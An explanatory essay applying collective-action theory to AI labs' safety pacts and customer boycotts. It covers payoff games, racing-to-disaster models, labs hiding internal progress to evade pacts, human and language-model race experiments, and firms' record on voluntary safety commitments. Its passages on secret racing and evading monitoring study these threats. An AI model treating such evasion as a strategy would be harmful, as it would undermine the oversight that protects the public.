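# Coordination and defection in AI firms' safety restraint and in consumer boycotts of AI firms

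## What do a safety pact between AI firms and a customer boycott have in common?

AI companies compete to release more capable systems, and some of their leaders believe that this competition makes the technology more dangerous. One remedy they have proposed is collective restraint, in which each firm holds back development or release on the understanding that its competitors do too. Customers who object to a company's conduct can organise a boycott, in which they refuse to buy from the company or use its products in order to change what it does.

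The safety pact and the boycott both began in 2026. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on the industry to slow the growth of its models' capabilities so that safety work could keep up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk endorsed the call, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development*. Earlier in the year, users of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, had cancelled in protest at the company. Each gave up a service they had chosen, and no single cancellation could matter much to a firm of OpenAI's size.

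The lab chiefs and the departing customers both wanted what economists call a public good, which is a benefit that nobody can feasibly withhold from some members of a group once the others have it. A lower risk of an AI disaster protects the lab that raced ahead as well as the lab that waited. If OpenAI changed its ways because some customers left, the customers who stayed would benefit too. This makes it possible to free-ride, which means benefiting from others' restraint or boycott without taking part. Defection is narrower, and means breaking a joint commitment, openly or secretly, while others still keep it. A customer who never promised anything can free-ride but can't defect. A lab that signs a pact and then secretly trains a model the pact forbids does both.

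### Four firms, two games

A small example shows why the temptation is so hard to resist. Each of four firms can restrain itself, but would lose 4 arbitrary units of value by doing so, perhaps through lost sales or falling behind in research. Each firm that restrains itself makes the world safer, which is worth 3 units to every firm, including itself.

If all four firms restrain themselves, each gains 3 from each firm's restraint, including its own, and gives up 4, so it ends with 8. If one defects, it still gains 3 from each of the other three and gives up nothing, so it ends with 9, while each of the others drops to 5. A firm that restrains itself alone gives up 4, gains 3 and ends with -1.

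Suppose instead that a single reckless lab is enough to cause the accident, so safety improves only if all four firms hold back. Full restraint is still worth 12 to each firm before costs, but anything less is worth nothing. The table gives one firm's payoff in both versions.

| Other firms that restrain themselves | Each act helps: firm restrains | Each act helps: firm does not | Only all four help: firm restrains | Only all four help: firm does not |
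|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | -1 | 0 | -4 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | -4 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 6 | -4 | 0 |
| 3 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 0 |

When each act of restraint helps, a firm does better by 1 unit if it refuses, whatever the others do. Its restraint creates 12 units of benefit, but 9 go to its rivals, and the 3 it keeps are less than the 4 it gives up. If all four firms reason this way, each ends with 0, but if all had shown restraint, each would have had 8. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It arises when a firm gives up more by showing restraint than it gains from its own restraint, but less than the whole group gains (here 3 < 4 < 12). This can happen even if every firm understands the table and sincerely prefers universal restraint to universal racing.

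When restraint helps only if every firm takes part, a firm no longer gains by defecting while the others restrain, because its payoff falls from 8 to 0. The risk is that it gives up 4 to restrain and another firm does not. This is an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but any of them can leave and catch a hare alone. The game has two stable outcomes, everyone restraining and nobody restraining, and which one occurs depends on how much the firms trust each other. In this example, restraint is a good bet if the chance that all three rivals will restrain is better than one in three, since the firm gives up 4 for a chance to gain 12. If the firm judges its rivals independently, it needs about 69 per cent confidence in each of them. With nine rivals and the same payoffs, it would need about 89 per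 cent.

The two games call for different remedies. Reassurance does little in a prisoner's dilemma, because a firm that is certain its rivals will hold back still gets 9 by defecting and only 8 by holding back. The payoffs have to change, through either a penalty of slightly more than 1 for defecting or a reward of the same size for holding back. In the assurance game, the firms need no penalty as long as they can believe each other. One device is the assurance contract, a pledge that binds each signer only once enough others have signed. If all four firms must sign before it takes effect, signing can never leave a firm with -4. The same contract might also collect four signatures in a prisoner's dilemma, since each firm would be choosing between 8 for signing and 0 for refusing. But each firm could still gain 1 by cheating after signing, so the contract would need an enforcer.

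ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access to a lab's internal systems and practices. If the labs are in an assurance game, honest reports from these evaluators could solve most of the problem. In a prisoner's dilemma, the other labs would only learn from the reports that a rival had cheated, and somebody would still have to penalize the cheating.

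*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a test of how AI models choose in strategic situations, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. For the paper, a language model matched the entries in a large catalogue of AI risks to six standard games, and the 604 entries that involved several interacting parties fitted about three games each on average. The matching was deliberately generous and relied on written descriptions rather than real payoffs, so it is weak evidence about any actual lab, but it is a reason not to assume that one game obviously applies.

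Dasdan (2025) is more confident, arguing in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a preliminary working paper, that in AI development defection is the better choice whatever the others do. The two games differ on exactly this point, and people in the industry describe it inconsistently. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei warns of a race to the bottom driven by commercial incentives, which sounds like a prisoner's dilemma. Yet when he discusses a speed limit between rival states, in a passage that ABC News quotes, he writes that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up rather little strategic advantage. If each of the four firms likewise gave up less by holding back, 2 instead of 4, it would benefit from doing so even alone, and there would be no dilemma to solve.

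### Why Olson thought that large groups fail

The classic account of how collective action changes as a group grows comes from the American economist Mancur Olson. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) argued that people with a common interest will not necessarily act together to further it, even if all the members of the group are rational and agree about what they want. Many social scientists of his day took it for granted that they would.

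Olson's opening example is about restraint among competitors. All the producers in a competitive market would like a higher price, and they could have one if they all produced less. But a producer who cuts output alone has less to sell, and the price falls just as far as it would have anyway. Each producer therefore wants the others to make the cut. Olson thought the price could be kept from falling almost only by intervention from outside the market, such as a tariff, a government price support or a cartel agreement.

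Olson gave three reasons why larger groups have more trouble providing themselves with a public good. Each member receives a smaller fraction of whatever good their own effort produces. It is also less likely that any one member, or any small set of members, gains enough to provide the good without the others' help. And a larger group needs more organising before it can achieve anything. He concluded that a large group will not supply itself with a public good unless its members face what he called selective incentives, which are rewards or penalties that depend on whether the individual has contributed. His best evidence was taxation. Patriotism is a powerful motive and almost everyone benefits from law and order, yet no major state in modern history has funded itself through voluntary contributions.

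In this theory, a group's size matters less than whether anyone would notice a missing contribution. Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member gains enough to supply the good alone, as would a firm in the example if its own restraint were worth 5 to it. In an "intermediate" group, no member gains that much, but each can tell whether the others are doing their part, and the group may or may not supply the good. A "latent" group is so large that one person's contribution makes no perceptible difference. Olson credits the philosopher David Hume with sensing this two centuries earlier. Hume wrote that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow because each sees that the project will fail if he doesn't do his part, but a thousand neighbours can't because each will look for an excuse to leave the work to the rest.

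*The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action* (Oliver and Marwell, 1988) criticises the argument about size, pointing out that it holds only when the cost of the good rises with the number of people who share it. In one example, the members of a university department must share computer terminals. One extra terminal is a tenth of what a department of ten needs but a hundredth of what a department of a hundred needs, so the incentive to buy one shrinks as the department grows. Software that everyone can use at once costs the same however many people use it, and a larger group is more likely to include someone willing and able to pay the whole fee. If one person in a hundred would do so, a group of ten has about a 10 per cent chance of including such a person, a group of a hundred has about a 60 per cent chance, and a group of a thousand is practically certain to include one. As an example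 of the pattern outside computing, the paper cites research on American campuses in which the size of the student body was the only significant predictor of demonstrations.

Whether a boycott resembles the terminals or the software depends on what moves the firm. If the firm gives way only when it loses a fixed share of its revenue, then the more customers it has, the more of them must leave, and the less each departure counts. Olson's pessimism then applies in full. If bad publicity or an embarrassed workforce is enough, a few thousand determined people may suffice, and a firm with a hundred million users is more likely to have them than a firm with a hundred thousand.

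### A handful of rivals and a crowd of strangers

The frontier labs, the companies that train models at or near the highest current level of capability, form an intermediate group in Olson's sense. When one of the four firms in the example defects, each of the others falls from 8 to 5. They will notice and can respond by racing too, in which case the defector would lose far more than the 1 it gained. Fear of this response may or may not keep a firm in the pact; Olson thought theory could not settle the question for groups of this size. The outcome also depends on how well the firms can see what the others are doing. They can see a competitor's new model on the day it is released, but not necessarily a training run inside the competitor's own data centre.

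Customers are a latent group. Suppose that a chatbot has a million subscribers, that each would value a change in the company's conduct at $50, and that every cancellation raises the chance of the change by one in a million. Cancelling costs a subscriber $5 in convenience. One cancellation then produces an expected benefit of $50 across the whole group, ten times its cost, but the person who cancels receives only a two-hundredth of a cent of it. This is the same prisoner's dilemma as in the four-firm example, but there each firm recovered three quarters of the cost of restraint, so a penalty worth the remaining quarter would keep it in line. The organiser of a boycott would have to compensate each participant for almost the entire $5, with no power to tax or fine anybody. Subscribers also cannot tell who has cancelled, so they cannot retaliate against those who quietly keep paying.

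People do join large boycotts, although by this logic no one should. Olson conceded that altruistic people might act in their group's interest, though he thought this usually had no practical importance, and he admitted that his theory was not particularly useful for studying philanthropic and religious organisations. Some boycotts resemble those organisations more than they resemble a trade association, because participants are acting on behalf of other people. The theory is better at predicting that many people who sympathise with a boycott will keep paying the firm.

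Customers have the easier task in one respect. They are not competitors, so a subscriber who stays with the chatbot takes nothing away from those who left, and a boycott can succeed without everyone taking part. Olson observed that when rival firms collude to raise a price, by contrast, the sales they give up go to whoever stays out of the deal. The same is partly true of a safety pact. If the lone defector among the four firms also wins business worth 1 from each of the three that held back, its payoff rises from 9 to 12, and theirs fall from 5 to 4. The closer a pact comes to needing every firm, the more any one of them can demand in return for joining. In Olson's view, a pledge that takes effect only when everyone has signed has the same problem, because each firm can deprive all the others of the benefit by refusing to sign, so every firm has a reason to hold out for a payment.

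## When would competing AI firms slow down together of their own accord?

The four firms in the earlier example chose only once, but real labs choose again every few months and can base each choice on what their rivals did last time. This can sustain an agreement to slow down without an outside enforcer, because each firm can threaten to give up its own restraint if another cheats.

In a simple model, two labs compete over a series of equal periods. Each lab earns 3 per period if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a lab that races as the other holds back earns 5. Both follow a rule called a grim trigger, holding back until the other races and then racing forever. Whether cheating is profitable depends on the discount factor δ, the value today of one unit of profit in the next period. It is below 1 because firms are impatient and the contest may end before the next period. A lab that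 keeps holding back earns 3 every period, which is worth 3/(1 − δ) in total. A lab that cheats earns 5 once and 1 in every later period, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Holding back is at least as profitable as cheating if δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

This assumes that the other lab finds out at once and responds in the next period. If the cheating stays hidden for three periods, the cheat collects 5 three times before the punishment begins. The condition becomes δ³ ≥ 0.5, so δ must be at least about 0.79. For twelve periods, δ must be at least 0.94. Two labs with a discount factor of 0.9 can sustain restraint if cheating stays hidden for six periods, but not seven. A lab can't make up for slow detection with a harsher threat, because in this example racing forever is already the worst it can do to its rival.

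Even very patient labs may fail to cooperate. If each expects the other to race, racing is its best reply, so mutual racing is always a stable outcome too. The payoffs are also disputed. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) denies that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, on the grounds that racing carries large risks of its own, has a smaller upside than its advocates suppose and makes opponents more likely to race. If the payoff from racing alone were less than 3, labs could sustain mutual restraint without threatening each other.

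A more basic problem with the repeated-game model is that each period starts afresh. In reality, a lab that races for a year keeps what it has built, and a bad enough accident would end the contest for everyone.

### Two firms and a safety threshold

Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026) builds both of these features into a model of two profit-maximising firms. Each firm chooses a development speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and its capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which stands for the state of safety research or of society's preparedness, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. There is no risk while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, disaster can strike at any moment, and the hazard (the rate at which disasters arrive) stays level or rises as the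 gap widens. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

Until then, a firm's profit is e^(αA − βB), where A is its own capability and B is its rival's. The firm's profit rises at rate α with its own progress and falls at rate β with its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms gain when they advance together. Both firms discount future profit at rate r.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour. In the racing profile, both firms always develop at full speed. In the pacing profile, tied firms race up to the threshold and then advance at speed g, which keeps them level with it. If one firm is behind, it races to catch up, and the leader chooses when to stop and wait.

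Suppose that g = 0.4, α = 0.5, β = 0.3 and r = 0.3 a year, and that the firms start level with each other and with the threshold. If both pace, each firm's profit grows at 0.4 × (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.08 a year without any risk. Discounted at 0.3, that profit is worth 1/(0.3 − 0.08), or about 4.5 times its current annual level. If both race, profit grows at 0.2 a year, but a constant hazard λ acts like extra discounting, so the race is worth 1/(0.3 − 0.2 + λ). Pacing is worth at least as much if λ is 0.12 a year or more, or about an 11 per cent chance of disaster in each year of racing. The general condition is λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β), which does not depend on r. Where the hazard rises with the gap, Fudenberg and Koh replace λ with the "effective hazard", the constant rate that would make a race from the threshold worth the same.

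The 0.12 is the profit growth that each firm gives up when both slow down. A firm that slows down alone gives up more, (1 − g)α or 0.30 a year, because its rival's progress keeps reducing its profit.

| Hazard per year of racing | Value of joint racing | Value of joint pacing | Profiles in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 5.0 | 4.5 | Racing only |
| 0.13 | 4.3 | 4.5 | Racing and pacing |
| 0.20 | 3.3 | 4.5 | Racing and pacing |
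| 0.35 | 2.2 | 4.5 | Pacing only |

The top row is the most troubling because both firms prefer to race at a hazard of 0.10, which gives a race an even chance of ending in disaster within seven years. No pact could help here, since the firms have nothing to gain from one. Either firm can also secure the racing payoff alone. If it races from the threshold, it sets the frontier itself, so it runs the same risk as in a joint race and earns at least as much. The firms accept this danger because Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' lost profits as a cost of disaster. They note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms gave any weight to the wider losses. Shareholders may tolerate a far higher hazard than the public would, and firms left to themselves will race at hazards between those two levels.

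When the hazard is between 0.12 and 0.30, the firms are in something like the assurance game. Both would be better off pacing, but a firm that expects its rival to race regardless does best to race too. Fudenberg and Koh give a case, with different numbers, in which a slightly more capable firm slows down and lets its rival catch up, in the vain hope that the rival will then slow down too. The attempt is worth 0.3396 to the firm, against 0.3448 from racing at once. That loss of about 1.5 per cent is enough to deter a profit-maximising firm. If the firms can respond to the whole history of play, they can again use a grim trigger, under which both pace until one departs from the path, and then both race forever. As long as the hazard never exceeds 0.30, this threat sustains permanent pacing from the threshold exactly when joint pacing is worth at least as much as joint racing.

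The firms' most profitable bargain may not be the safe one, though. Fudenberg and Koh prove that for part of the middle range, between 0.12 and 0.20 with these numbers, both firms can earn more by taking turns at risky development than by pacing. Two labs could therefore cooperate and still expose everyone else to the risk of disaster.

Above 0.30, all firms racing is no longer an equilibrium. A firm with a lead would rather slow down for a while, even if its rival never does, because the period of safety is worth more to it than the ground it loses. But in this model, a pacing firm slows down only if the threshold is near enough. With a constant hazard of 0.20, tied firms that had already passed the threshold would wait up to about 1.3 years for safety work to catch up. If it needed longer, they would race on permanently, because the hazard continues during the wait and the losses from waiting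 would outweigh the benefit. In practice, this means the time to agree on pacing is before capability has run far ahead of safety work.

Faster safety work helps because firms then give up less speed when they pace. If g rose from 0.4 to 0.7, the two boundaries would fall by half, to 0.06 and 0.15. More patient firms also pace more readily if the hazard grows with the gap, since they give more weight to the dangerous later stages of a race. Neither change guarantees that firms will pace. When risk rises linearly with the gap, Fudenberg and Koh find that racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety work moves almost as fast as the firms can.

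### Hidden progress

The analysis so far assumes that each firm can see what the other is doing. But labs use AI models internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a lag between building a capability and deploying it. The rival sees only deployed capability, and only deployed capability produces profit or risk. A firm that secretly races for a lag of L years builds a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival can react, and it keeps that lead when the rival starts racing too. This makes the detection problem worse than in the repeated game, where a cheat had no lasting advantage once the punishment began.

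The disclosure lag that a pact can survive rises steeply with the hazard. With the numbers above and a constant hazard, joint pacing survives a lag of about three months if the hazard is 0.13, about nine months if it is 0.15, and 2.3 years if it is 0.20. Above 0.30 it survives any lag, and below 0.12 no pact works even with immediate disclosure. A lag also makes joint racing a possible equilibrium at every level of hazard, including those above 0.30. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an embedded evaluator could shorten the lag by reporting on models before their release.

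This version assumes that hidden models are harmless. If an unreleased model could cause a disaster, a firm racing in secret would take on the risk before it collected the profit. That would make cheating less attractive but a hidden race more dangerous.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) place the danger in development itself. They open with an exchange at Davos in January 2026, when an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he answered. Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but said that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. In their model, each firm advances at full speed until it stops, and stopping is permanent. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the frontier never passes a certain ceiling, because at that point each knows that its own stop will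 prompt the other's. If firms learn of each other's stops after a long enough delay, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain.

They then assume that each firm suspects its rival may be the kind that will never stop. If trust is low, both firms race to disaster in every equilibrium. If trust is intermediate, they may stop at once or never, and somewhat faster detection can make matters worse. A firm that will soon learn whether its rival has stopped can wait and stop second, but if both firms wait, neither stops. Stopping first becomes safe again only when detection is faster still. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore undermine a fragile pact, although this result depends on stopping being irreversible. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a firm that stopped too early could start again.

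### What changes with more firms

Neither model is a forecast, and *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* leaves out several things that labs would worry about. It has only two firms. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh note that the argument for their ceiling extends to any number of firms, but it holds only if every stop is visible immediately. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* also doesn't let new firms enter. If a newcomer overtook two pacing firms, they would bear the losses from restraint without reducing the risk, because only the leader's capability creates risk.

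The model also treats development as free. Racing is expensive in reality, and if slowing down saved firms money, pacing would be more attractive than the table suggests. Disagreement about the danger would make pacing less attractive. In the model, both firms know the hazard and can see where the safety threshold is. A firm that put the hazard at 0.05 would value the race at 6.7 and pacing at 4.5, so the threat of a race would not persuade it to slow down, however alarmed its rival was.

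The standard reference on how the number of competitors matters is much older. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins the race. Its AI then works with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. Unlike Fudenberg and Koh's firms, the teams also care who wins. Each team's "enmity" ranges from 0, where it doesn't mind a rival succeeding, to 1, where it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

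Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when enmity is 1 and the maximum capability is 2. At that maximum, the largest possible difference in capability counts for twice as much as dropping every precaution.

| Number of teams | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five | 60% | 67% | 67% |

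More teams make the race more dangerous because a team that cuts corners on safety bears the extra risk only if it wins, and it wins less often against more rivals. The advantage from cutting corners does not shrink in the same way. But extra teams can make the race safer if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

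Armstrong and colleagues find that the race is safest when nobody knows how capable anyone is, which seems to contradict Fudenberg and Koh. When all capabilities are public, the strongest team sets its safety according to its lead over the runner-up, and it takes hardly any precautions if the two are close. Public information can still be safer than private information when enmity and maximum capability are low.

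Differences in what the firms learn and whether they can act on it explain most of the contradiction. In Armstrong and colleagues' race, each team chooses once, so nobody can reward restraint or punish defection, and learning that a rival is close only gives a team reason to hurry. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms choose repeatedly and watch each other's conduct. A pact between labs would therefore benefit most from prompt news that a member had exceeded the agreed pace. Detailed news of how close each competitor was to the next breakthrough might help little or even do harm. It would be hard to share the first kind of information without the second, since evidence that a lab has exceeded the agreed pace is also evidence of how far it has got.

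### People in a simulated race

All of this assumes that firms calculate well. An experiment with human players gives some idea of how people behave under similar pressure. It uses a version of the race in *To regulate or not* (2019), where safe development is slower and costs more, and developers who choose unsafe development bear the risk themselves.

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also earned more in every round, 2.4 rather than 1 if the rival chose Safe and 2 rather than 0.6 if the rival chose Unsafe. After five rounds, the race had a 20 per cent chance of ending each round. The player in front at the end won 100 points,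 or 50 in a tie. But a winner could lose everything they had earned, with a probability that rose in proportion to their share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. The main analysis covers 338 participants.

Over a race of nine rounds, the expected length, two players who always chose Safe would finish with 59 points each. Two who always chose Unsafe would expect 61 points each if the maximum risk was 10 per cent, 27 if it was 60 per cent and 7 if it was 90 per cent. Mutual restraint was therefore far better for both players in the two riskier groups, but either could gain more by breaking it. In the 90 per cent group, a player who chose Unsafe in just one round against a rival who always chose Safe would take the whole prize at a 10 per cent risk of losing everything, for an expected 99 points.

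Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered the prediction that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, but the rates of Unsafe play were practically identical. The researchers had also predicted that people's attitudes to risk, measured beforehand with a choice between gambles, would influence how often they chose Unsafe, but the data did not support this either.

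They added the 10 per cent group later, after seeing that behaviour did not fit their original model. That group differed from the other two, but they describe the difference inconsistently. In one caption they report more Unsafe play in the riskier groups, whereas their test statistics and regression coefficients imply less. One would also expect less Unsafe play where the risk is higher, and their revised model predicted this.

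In exploratory analysis, which looks for patterns that researchers did not predict, players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. In the regressions that include every interaction between the recent choices and the state of the race, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 or 1.9 times as high after a rival's Unsafe choice, for a player who had just chosen Safe and whose position was average. This resembles tit-for-tat, which can sustain cooperation but can also keep a race going once somebody has started it. The factor is only about 1.3, just short of the usual standard of statistical significance, in the type of model that the researchers had registered in advance, which allows some pairs to be more prone to Unsafe play than others. Some of the apparent imitation may therefore reflect differences between pairs.

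The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one further ahead was less likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result is significant in only one of the two full regressions (p = 0.048, against 0.113 in the other). After a player had chosen Unsafe, the relationship tended to reverse. Players who opened with Unsafe tended to choose it more often later, though this too is only marginally significant in the full analysis. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that none of these associations shows cause and effect, because every choice depends on the whole history of the race.

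The experiment's null result may be its most useful finding about voluntary restraint. Raising the risk that reckless players themselves faced from 60 to 90 per cent made no measurable difference to their choices, even though it should have made mutual Unsafe play disastrous for them. In the researchers' evolutionary model, where successful strategies spread by imitation, the same increase cuts Unsafe play from 98 per cent of choices to about 2 per cent at the main reference setting. A version with much weaker selection and more random variation fits the participants better. If managers responded to danger as weakly as these players did, Fudenberg and Koh's sharp boundaries would be poor guides to their behaviour. But the players were strangers with small sums at stake who could not talk to each other or sign an agreement. An accident also harmed only the player who caused it, so the experiment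 didn't test whether people would hold back together to avoid a disaster that they would all share.

### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) replaced the human players with language models. They also re-ran the main regression on the human data and obtained almost exactly the same coefficients, so the human result is at least not a calculation error.

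Seven models played the two-player race. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices ranged from 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Opus 5 at 33 per cent and the human participants at 56 per cent. GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, at 54 per cent, but no single factor predicted its choices well, whereas the rival's previous move was by far the best predictor of a person's next choice. People also varied much more from one to another than runs of the same model did. GPT-5-nano, for instance, followed a cautious pattern in 99 per cent of its races, compared with 39 per cent for the human players.

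These rates are not reliable evidence of the models' considered views on safety. Pham and colleagues tested a separate small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on its grasp of the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 per cent of the time and gave correct expected payoffs in only 17 per cent of cases. They did not report the same full test for the seven models that played. The rates also depended heavily on instructions. Telling a model that its company's executive was very willing to take risks, instead of very averse to them, raised its Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. Human participants' own risk attitudes had almost no relation to how they played.

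Pham and colleagues also ran 180 races with three, four or five players, using two of the models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 16, 27 and 22 per cent of decisions respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano in 84, 87 and 84 per cent. Neither series rises steadily with the number of competitors, although Armstrong and colleagues' model would suggest such a rise in most conditions. But each added player also changed the payoffs and lengthened the prompt, so the races can't isolate the effect of having more rivals.

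## Did AI firms keep the safety promises they made between 2023 and early 2026?

Unlike the players in those experiments, who could not make promises to each other, AI firms have made many safety promises since 2023, some to governments and some in their own policies. Outsiders have checked a few of them.

AI firms made their first major set of safety promises in July 2023, three years before the White House accord of September 2026. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more firms, including IBM and Nvidia, signed in September 2023, and Apple signed in July 2024. The firms promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to label AI-generated sound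 and images, report publicly on their models, study the risks to society and help with problems such as climate change and cancer.

The firms promised to start immediately and continue until regulation covered the same issues. The White House set up no system for checking compliance, and firms faced no penalty for doing nothing. The promises dealt mainly with testing, security, research and disclosure. None of the specific actions listed was to delay or withhold a model, so a firm could keep every promise and still race its competitors.

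### Scores against the White House commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no tests worded directly from the White House text, such as whether a firm had a programme to detect insider threats. Two of the researchers separately scored each of the sixteen firms on every test, using only what the firms had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, about 76 per cent, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

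The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent (25 of 30 tests), followed by Anthropic at 80, Google at 77 and Microsoft at 73. Amazon and Meta each scored 67. Apple, which had signed only about five months before the cut-off, scored 13.

A low score does not prove that a firm broke its promises, because firms had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments and may have kept other work private. Firms with high scores might have done the same things without the promises. Every firm reported what its models could do, for example, but this also helps to advertise the models. Some of the scoring was also lenient. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its work with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

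The firms scored lowest on protecting model weights. Eleven scored zero, none got full marks and the average was about 17 per cent. (Wang and colleagues also give an average of 22.9 per cent, but this doesn't match the scores they report for individual firms.) Some firms may have disclosed little because details of their defences would help thieves, and others largely don't develop models. Secrecy is a weaker explanation for the next lowest average, 34 per cent for rewarding outsiders who report flaws, because firms have to publicise a reward for it to attract reports. The highest average, 92 per cent for labelling AI-generated sound and images, overstates the firms' performance because those that made no such models passed automatically.

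The results on sharing information matter most for a safety pact. Nine of the sixteen firms showed that they shared information with other companies. Only OpenAI and Anthropic passed the test for sharing it with government, by agreeing to give the US AI Safety Institute access to their models for risk assessments.

The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the safe development of advanced AI. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Members averaged 74 per cent and the other ten firms 41 per cent. The gap may have causes other than membership, because all six members were in the first group to sign, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the practices of that group already fitted the commitments better. Membership also helped firms pass one of the tests directly, because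 the researchers counted the Forum as a channel for sharing information about risks. Inflection, the only firm in the first group outside the Forum, scored 37 per cent, but a single firm is weak evidence of the Forum's effect.

The Frontier Model Forum's clearer contribution is shared guidance. Its *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), for example, covers ways to test whether safeguards work, including attacks by outside experts and rewards for finding flaws. Common methods make it easier for a lab to judge whether a rival's safeguards match its own, which becomes important once labs make their own restraint depend on that judgment.

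### The Seoul deadline

In May 2024, sixteen organisations made more demanding promises at a summit in Seoul. The signers included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Zhipu from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025, setting out what level of risk it would consider intolerable and how it would stay below that level. Each also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below that level (text reproduced in AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024).

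This promise could require a firm to give up a product. But each signer chose its own thresholds, and the text included no penalty for a breach. There was already some reason to doubt that firms would keep it. At the Bletchley summit six months earlier, four leading developers had agreed to let outsiders test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of the four had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute pre-release access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

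Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind met the Seoul deadline early, with frameworks in place by the end of May 2024. The other signers' record is more mixed. Nine days after the deadline, the watchdog group The Midas Project announced on EIN Presswire (2025) that most of the sixteen signers, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not fulfilled every part of the promise. This is a stricter test than publishing on time. Meta, for example, had released its first framework shortly before the summit.

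METR, a nonprofit that studies the safety of frontier models, later counted twelve published policies in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, ten of them from original Seoul signers. In March 2025, it had also mentioned similar documents from IBM and Samsung.

| Original Seoul signers | Record on publishing a framework |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Published by the end of May 2024 |
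| Meta | Published shortly before the February 2025 summit |
| IBM, Samsung | Published similar documents by March 2025 |
| Amazon, Cohere, G42, Microsoft, Naver, xAI | Appear on METR's later list, which gives no publication dates |
| Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | Not among the firms METR names |

So at least twelve of the sixteen eventually published something, though METR's list can't show how many of the six in the fourth row were late. Later frameworks are also weaker evidence of voluntary restraint. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, by a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), notes that by 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had published separate frameworks to meet legal duties in California and the European Union.

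### Promises that depend on rivals

The Seoul text made no exception for a firm whose rivals were careless. Several firms have since written one into their own policies.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) distinguishes "High" capabilities, which significantly worsen existing routes to severe harm, from "Critical" ones, which open new routes. OpenAI promises not to release a model with either kind of capability until its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. But if another developer builds or releases such a system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI could "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require".

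OpenAI set conditions for loosening its safeguards in response to a rival. It must rigorously confirm what the rival has done and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer" and share information to support that claim. The clause still drew criticism, as Fortune (2025) reported the day after OpenAI published it.

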